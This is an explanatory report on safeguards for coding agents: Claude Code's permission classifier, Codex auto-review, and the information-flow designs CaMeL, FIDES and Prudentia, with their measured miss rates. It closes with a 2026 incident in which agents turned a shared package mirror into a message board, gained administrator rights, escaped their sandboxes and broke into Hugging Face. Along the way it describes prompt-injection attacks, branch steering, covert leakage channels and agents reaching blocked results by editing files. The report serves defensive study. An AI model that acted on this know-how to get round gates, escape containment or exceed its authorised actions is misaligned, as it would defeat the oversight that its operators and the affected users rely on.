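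The exemption for file edits leaves a larger gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared cluster. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those edits affected things the user had not authorised Claude to touch. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect.

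Claude wasn't trying to evade the gate. The researchers had simulated the services with files in the project folder, so most software projects would offer fewer opportunities of this kind. But many teams keep settings for live systems in project files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier checks edits to certain protected files but not edits to ordinary project files.

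### The two stages

The classifier starts with a fast filter that reads the transcript and gives a one-word verdict. The filter is told to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the filter flags a call, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The input to the two stages differs only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

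The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should consider the script's contents. It must then decide whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. Anything Claude chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

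More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security, running unfamiliar code and bypassing review. A specific request can override most of them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which no request can override, for sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

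### Incoming content, subagents and refusals

A separate scanner, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks web pages, files and command output before Claude reads them. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning but does not remove the text. To succeed, an attack therefore has to influence Claude despite the probe and then get Claude to make a tool call that the classifier accepts.

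Claude can also hand part of a task to a subagent, another agent it directs. Claude's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so anything Claude asks for would look authorised. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with the user's own request. It reviews the subagent's actions as usual, then checks the work again at the end in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this final check finds a problem, Claude still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

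When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, automated runs with no user present ended at this point. They now continue, although the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

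### Why the classifier does not see the agent's words

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations and reasoning because Anthropic worries that an agent could use them to argue for a bad action. An agent about to delete a shared job might write that the user had approved this earlier, or that the job was definitely its own. An honestly mistaken agent would write the same thing and might be just as persuasive.

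Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since hostile text usually enters through them. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's credentials to a web address for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but its input still shows that Claude is about to send credentials to an address the user didn't mention, which is reason enough to block the call.

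Anthropic tried giving the classifier two other sets of inputs. When the classifier also received Claude's messages and the tool results, it was worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and that Claude's framing influenced the verdict. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic did not publish figures for either version.

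The chosen design prevents the classifier from seeing where the details of an action came from. If Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect of withholding tool results from a permission checker. Nine models judged the same recorded actions, using a procedure based on the gate in Qwen Code, another coding agent. When the user's request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60 percent of forbidden cancellations without tool results and only 4 percent with them. When requests did not state such limits, tool results did not reduce misses overall. Tool results seem to help mainly when the user has given a rule to check them against. The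 study did not test hostile text aimed at the classifier, so it doesn't show how much safety Anthropic would give up by including tool results.

Anthropic now gives the classifier some of the missing facts in other ways. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the repository's state directly and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public repository. The classifier can also read the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains standing instructions for Claude. This is useful when the user wrote the file, but in a project downloaded from a stranger, the file may contain the stranger's instructions.

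### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of data:

| Test set | What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

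The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number" because these cases are real. But it reflects only about nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier would block

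- 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless calls
- 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 dangerous calls

About two of the ten dangerous calls would run, and five out of six blocks would be false alarms. The fast filter alone would catch about nine of the ten but also block about 850 harmless calls. The reasoning stage therefore avoids about 800 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous call.

That trade-off is good if the extra call deletes an afternoon's work, but bad if it deletes a company's customer records. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining false alarms cause fairly little disruption because Claude usually finds another way to continue.

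### When the classifier misjudges consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

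The classifier does much worse when requests are vague. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it missed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. The overall miss rate was 81 percent, including file edits that skipped the classifier. It also blocked 32 percent of the authorised actions it reviewed. The researchers deliberately made permitted and forbidden targets look alike, and warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17 percent.

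Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with a newer version of Claude Code, and its classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions. They also tested Codex and Qwen Code. Across all three agents, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but didn't mention that other people's files were off limits.

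When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67 to 8 percent, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42 to 2 percent. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an unauthorised action.

It seems harsh to count these misses against the gate when nobody had given it the rule, but Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat Claude's own choices as unauthorised, and a classifier that did so consistently should have blocked many of these actions. The added limits were also unusually complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, whereas few users would think to write down every restriction.

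A more capable model may not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the classifier's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, Opus refused to answer any request in the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses appeared to fall from 10 of 24 to 1.

Because the classifier relies heavily on the user's messages, it offers less protection when the harmful instruction comes from one of those messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction was in the user's input. The hard deny on exfiltration is designed to block cases like Anthropic's phishing exercise, but it doesn't cover other harmful requests.

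### Commands that do more than the user expects

A user can also authorise a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the program's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables.

The researchers' own system uses a sandbox to give the approving model a short report of a command's effects. The report on the database update showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block the command. In both cases the agent then completed the task safely. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. The system resembles Sandlock's dry run, except that a model reviews the changes instead of a person.

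Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, raises a similar problem with malicious packages. A project's instructions might tell the agent to fetch files with an unfamiliar package before running the tests. The command would look like part of the job, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the package from stealing data. A sandbox such as Sandlock could prevent the theft if it had the right policy.

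### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it rules about where different kinds of data could go and more information about the repository.

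Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. But Anthropic did not report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions. The 7 percent figure also does not replace the 17 percent from March, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the March cases were real attempts to help.

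Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. A successful attempt would have caused harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with auto-review, 42 of the 720 attempts succeeded (5.83 percent).

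Most of Claude's resistance to attacks in this test came from the models themselves. With all permission checks off, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time, equivalent to about two in 2,160 attempts, which left little room to measure what auto mode adds. The effect of a gate is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, because attacks on that model succeeded 19 percent of the time without auto-review.

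The comparison between companies has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so neither company's built-in browser safeguards were active. The attack developers had optimised the scenarios against an older Claude model. Ten attempts at the same scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote its product, so Willison is right to ask for more independent confirmation.

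Anthropic's other evidence also favors auto mode over manual approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

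### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's auto-review for Codex, released in April 2026, depends more on the sandbox than auto mode does. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews requests to go beyond it, for example to use the network or edit a file elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

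OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that also doesn't receive the agent's private chain of thought, but does receive its visible messages and the tool results. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only commands. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier usually can't. But misleading statements by the agent and hostile text in tool results can also reach the reviewer. OpenAI's own attack tests found cases in which it could be misled into approving commands.

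Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer missed about 10 percent of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7 percent of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included deletions and tampering, it missed about 10 percent, though the researchers considered many of the missed actions too minor to block. Anthropic's figure of 17 percent is higher, but it comes from real incidents.

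On Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the Codex reviewer missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, even though it had the tool results. It still missed 20 to 26 percent when the limits were stated. These results don't prove that Codex's reviewer is worse than Claude Code's, because each product judged only its own agent's actions.

The researchers traced some of these remaining misses to how the reviewer makes decisions. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk. It approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible, even though it had correctly identified the lack of consent.

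OpenAI also warns that auto-review isn't a defence against an agent that strategically hides its aims. Such an agent could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review does not check. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for this case, including of the agent's chain of thought.

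## CaMeL and the tracking of where data may flow

When Claude Code's classifier reviews an attempt to cancel a job, it usually can't determine where the agent got the job's number. To address this problem, information flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity and restricts where each kind may go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents through CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design. CaMeL treats outside text as potentially hostile and limits what it can affect, rather than trying to recognise prompt injections.

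### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but cannot call tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name ("the address from step 2") without seeing them.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw that CaMeL's designers found in this pattern. If the assistant has to look up an email address in a file, text planted in the file can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant still follows the plan and sends one email, but to the wrong person.

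CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. Before either model opens a file, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter then runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary function that takes the call and its labels as input and either allows or denies the call.

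The interpreter and the policies are conventional code, so hostile text can't change how they work. CaMeL is therefore closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a gate that relies on a model's judgement is.

### Sending the notes to Bob

Suppose a user called Alice asks her assistant to "send the notes from today's meeting to Bob". Alice, Bob and Carol can all open the notes, which contain Bob's address. Somebody has also pasted in text from an outsider, including an instruction to use a different address for Bob. The privileged model writes this plan:

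```
notes = find_notes("today's meeting")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

The interpreter labels the values as follows:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| "today's meeting" | Alice's request (trusted) | Anyone |
| `notes` | Notes file (untrusted) | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Notes file, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | Alice, Bob, Carol |

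Suppose the policy allows an email if the address comes from a trusted source, or if the recipient may already read everything in the message. The request then runs like this:

1. The privileged model writes the plan from Alice's request alone, so the planted instruction cannot add a step, such as a second email.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them untrusted, because people other than Alice can write in them.
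3. The quarantined model reads the notes, follows the planted instruction and returns `mallory@example.net`. The interpreter gives this address the same labels as the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy. The address comes from an untrusted source and Mallory isn't a permitted reader of the notes, so the policy denies the call.

Without the planted instruction, the quarantined model would have returned Bob's real address. That address would also be untrusted, but Bob already has permission to read the notes, so the email would go out. Willison describes a simpler policy that accepts only trusted addresses and can ask the user about any other. Under that policy, Alice might have to approve even the correct email.

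A reasoning monitor would find nothing suspicious in the privileged model's chain of thought, since that model never received the notes. The quarantined model's chain of thought might mention a new address for Bob, but this would look like an ordinary part of its task.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. To test security, it plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. An early version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67 percent of the tasks (quoted in Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*).

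Later tests confirm that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but several found that agents complete fewer tasks with it. In *Kairos* (2026), one undefended agent completed 87 percent of harmless tasks, and 28 percent of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL and its policies, the agent completed 40 percent of the tasks, and 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also found a completion rate of about 30 percent. These tests used different models and set CaMeL up differently, so none gives a definitive figure.

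Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 97 tasks with no attacks present, and it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan didn't do what the user had asked. Most of the other 26 occurred because a policy blocked a harmless plan.

A stronger model can write better plans, but CaMeL's policies still block forbidden actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the more capable GPT-5.2. It completed 67 percent of the tasks with the policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. Some of these tasks ask the agent to read a bill and pay it. The payment details then come from an untrusted file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

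Planning in advance is also difficult because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must document the format of every tool's results. And if a user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't plan the steps in advance because they depend on what the list contains.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for the situations it might encounter, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark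 of computer tasks.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *AgentSys* reports a larger difference, with 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL and 0.82 million for the undefended agent. Some of this work is wasted when a policy blocks the last step of a long plan. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the plan before any tool runs. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depended on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a file.

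The loss of performance seems to be shrinking as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that require several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched the policies off, so these figures measure only the loss from planning in advance.

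Stronger models may also need CaMeL less. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time against undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in a large test. Willison argues for CaMeL out of the same concern, that a defence which stops 99 percent of attacks is inadequate if attackers can keep trying until one works.

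### FIDES and the spread of labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planning model selects one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it.

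The planner can also read the variable. This makes the whole conversation untrusted, and policies then restrict what the agent may do. An agent could read a to-do list and work out which tasks to do, which CaMeL's privileged model can't do, but the agent might need the user's approval for each task.

Labels combine by a simple rule. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

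and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One email, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here. The same rule that limits prompt injection also prevents an honest mistake.

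But it can be too strict. The agent couldn't automatically send Marco a reply that merely told him to wait until Friday, because it had read Priya's email before writing the reply. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this problem "label creep". As an agent reads more, its labels become more restrictive, until it can do very little. FIDES reduces label creep by keeping untrusted data in variables, away from the rest of the conversation.

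In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four environments, and attackers succeeded 152 times. With FIDES and its policies, no genuine attack succeeded, but the completion rate fell to 50 percent. An agent that used labels and policies but read everything directly, without variables, completed 42 percent. When FIDES hid data in variables but had its policies turned off, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

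Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for developers in May. In its main example, a public bug report tricks an agent into reading a file of passwords. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the file's private label stops it from posting the contents in a public comment. Worryingly, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the product treats data from that tool as trusted and public. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse the default.

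### Who may lower a label

An information flow system needs a way to relax its labels, or it will block too much legitimate work. Declassification lets more people read a piece of data, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. Both weaken the protection, so it matters who can authorise them.

FIDES can relax a rule when an answer is too short to carry an instruction. If the planner only needs a yes or no, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, it can restrict the quarantined model to those two answers. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, even though it came from an untrusted email. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't insert a new task. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell whether such an exception was harmless or a leak. Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their AgentDojo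 tests.

FIDES can also allow a disclosure if the agent decided on it before reading anything untrusted. If Alice asks the agent to send a salary list to a new accountant, the accountant may not be among the list's permitted readers. But the decision came from Alice's request, so a policy can allow the disclosure on the assumption that she intended it. If the agent reads an outsider's email first, that assumption no longer holds, and the agent has to ask Alice.

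Microsoft researchers built Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce the number of such questions. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps that need approval (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

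Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar option for declassification, because whether it is right to share private information depends heavily on the situation. The user therefore has to approve each disclosure that the policy would otherwise block.

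| | CaMeL | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | Before anyone reads outside data | One step at a time | One step at a time, knowing the policies |
| How labels spread | From value to value | From value to value, and to the whole conversation if the planner opens untrusted data | As in FIDES |
| How a restriction can be relaxed | User approves a blocked call | Policy accepts short answers or disclosures decided in a trusted context; user approves a blocked call | User can also endorse untrusted data |
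| When the user gets a question | A policy blocks a call | A policy blocks a call | A policy blocks a call, or the planner requests an endorsement |

Garby and colleagues let the privileged model itself endorse data, but only in the plan it writes before reading anything untrusted. If Alice asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan can allow it to use the payment details in the bill. The endorsement appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded.

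### How often the user gets a question

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with undefended agents make information flow control look worse than it is. Real products often ask for approval before any consequential action, while benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each system would need in the AgentDojo tasks it completed.

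An agent that used OpenAI's o3-mini and asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in total. Basic labels and policies reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar completion rates. If nobody was available to give approval, the first agent could complete only 24 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent for FIDES and 59 percent for Prudentia.

With another model, o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 approvals, or roughly one for every two completed tasks. Prudentia needed 19, or roughly one for every four, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73 percent, compared with 76 percent for FIDES).

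Kolluri and colleagues counted these questions in tests without attacks and assumed the user would approve them. For the security results, they assumed the user would spot and refuse every malicious action. Real users are less careful, and Anthropic found that users of Claude Code paid less attention to its prompts as they saw more of them. Asking less often should therefore help, but a mistaken endorsement can do more damage than a mistaken approval. If a user endorses an email with ten tasks and overlooks a planted eleventh, the agent may carry out the eleventh too.

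The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone also has to write and update the security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

### False content for a permitted recipient

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the plan. If the labels and policies are right, it also prevents a tool from sending labelled data directly to someone who isn't allowed to have it. In the banking tests, Garby and colleagues found that in about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other attacks could succeed within a normal plan, so stopping them depended on the policy.

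Neither protection ensures that the content is true. Suppose Alice had asked for a summary of the notes, and the planted text included a false claim that the meeting had approved a larger budget. The quarantined model might repeat this in its summary, and the policy would allow the assistant to send the summary to Bob because he is a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. A policy could require the content itself to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't summarise anything outsiders wrote.

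The two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent also relied on false content. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent made the wrong payment while following the user's instructions. The same kind of attack succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers consider it outside the system's scope. Stopping it without blocking every such payment would require judging whether the payment request was plausible, which labels cannot do.

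False data can also affect which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". If a plan includes a step to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can make the agent click on it. The privileged model wrote that step, but for real cookie notices. Policies are less useful here because a click might close a notice or open a malicious site. The researchers tested additional checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but found weaknesses in those too.

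CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious prompt. CaMeL's privileged model could have written the theft into its plan, and a policy that trusted addresses supplied by the user would have allowed it.

### Leaks through timing, errors and the number of steps

A program can reveal a secret without sending it to anyone, through what Lampson called covert channels. Suppose an agent looks up an exchange rate on a public website once for each unpaid invoice. Every request is harmless, but the website's owner can count the requests and learn how many invoices are unpaid. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through errors and timing. If a program stops only when a balance is below a certain amount, an observer who notices that it stopped learns that the balance is below that amount. A program that takes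 longer to process larger values can also reveal how large they are.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such leaks. An observer who sees the order of tool calls may be able to infer private information from it, and their guarantee doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages. They consider full protection against leaks through the agent's choices too restrictive, because it would essentially bar an agent that had read anything private from using tools with publicly visible effects.

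CaMeL's interpreter tracks some of these indirect effects. If a program sends an email only when a balance exceeds a threshold, the interpreter treats the decision to send it as private. But Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter misses cases where a secret makes the program leave a value unchanged. It updates a value's label only when the program changes the value, so the label stays the same even though the unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. Researchers have known about this problem in information flow systems since the 1970s.

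Another gap is that CaMeL doesn't track labels in the code outside the interpreter that manages retries. When a plan fails, CaMeL asks the privileged model for a corrected version. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so although one failure reveals very little, repeated attempts can reveal more. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers recognised this risk and censor information from failed attempts, though this provides no formal guarantee.

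Garby and colleagues closed both gaps in their own system and proved its protection with the proof checker Lean. Their agent first tests its plan on artificial data, so failed attempts don't depend on the user's secrets. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

Tallam and Miller suggest measures such as limiting how often a step can repeat, combining many requests into one, and making operations take the same time whatever the data. In the invoice example, the agent could fetch the exchange rate once and reuse it.

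### Labels between agents

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of those designers, found that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL.

In their example, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating and database agents correctly treated the information as untrusted, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treats its user's requests as trusted. The messaging agent therefore wrote a plan that also emailed the information to an outsider.

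The researchers fixed this by separating instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The interpreter does not put anything from a tool's output into the instructions, and passes that data separately with its labels attached. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the new protocol.

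The protocol covers only agents that call one another directly. In May, an OpenAI agent left a note for other agents in a shared package store. Protecting agents that communicate this way would require the store to preserve the labels and every agent that reads from it to respect them.

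## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In May 2026, an agent left a note in a package store that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without contacting the internet directly. By mid-July, other agents had used the store to exchange messages and then to escape their sandbox, and had broken into Hugging Face. Alarms went off at OpenAI twice before the break-in and once after it ended.

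### The boundary as designed

OpenAI's research platform gave each training or test run its own container, with a shell, Python and other tools. The platform controlled network access separately from the container, under rules that varied by task. The runs behind the July break-in had no direct internet access.

Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI provided a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI expected it to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. Some runs could also read web pages through a separate cache, under rules that OpenAI set centrally.

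The mirror had internet access so that it could fetch packages. Agents from different runs shared it, and many logged in with the same credential. Artifactory isn't designed to isolate its users from one another, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that even the minimal permissions for installing packages let an agent create entries that other agents could see.

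In Lampson's terms, OpenAI trusted the mirror instead of confining it. But the mirror was a large commercial product with undiscovered flaws, and some of the agents using it were being tested on how well they could find and exploit flaws. In practice the mirror was part of the boundary, so the boundary could be no more secure than the mirror.

### From stray files to a message board

The first known file that an agent wrote to the mirror dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent received a training task to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It couldn't do so because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make the mirror fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

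Four days later, another agent wrote the note asking for a protein database file. On 13 May, agents exploring the mirror began to find such notes and add their own. They didn't need to exploit any flaw to do this.

By 26 May, agents had learned, partly from the board, to make the mirror contact outside addresses for them. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention responding, though it concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

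On the same day, agents in a separate run wrote to Hugging Face through the web cache, using login tokens that users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July break-in.

### Two alarms before the break-in

The next stage involved ExploitGym, an academic benchmark with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must develop a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark without its usual safeguards against hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

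On 26 June, agents taking this test exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the mirror. The next day, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach other systems. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

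The agents used the mirror so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alarm the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and to plugins that let agents run commands on the server. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable paths before bringing up a new copy. But the leaders of the incident response did not recognise how significant the message board was, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

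OpenAI had repaired the mirror without changing its place in the design, so agents from separate runs still shared a server that could reach the internet. The new restrictions stopped three early attempts to contact outside addresses, but an agent reached a public bug-tracking site just after midnight on 8 July. This was about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined from the restarted tests began.

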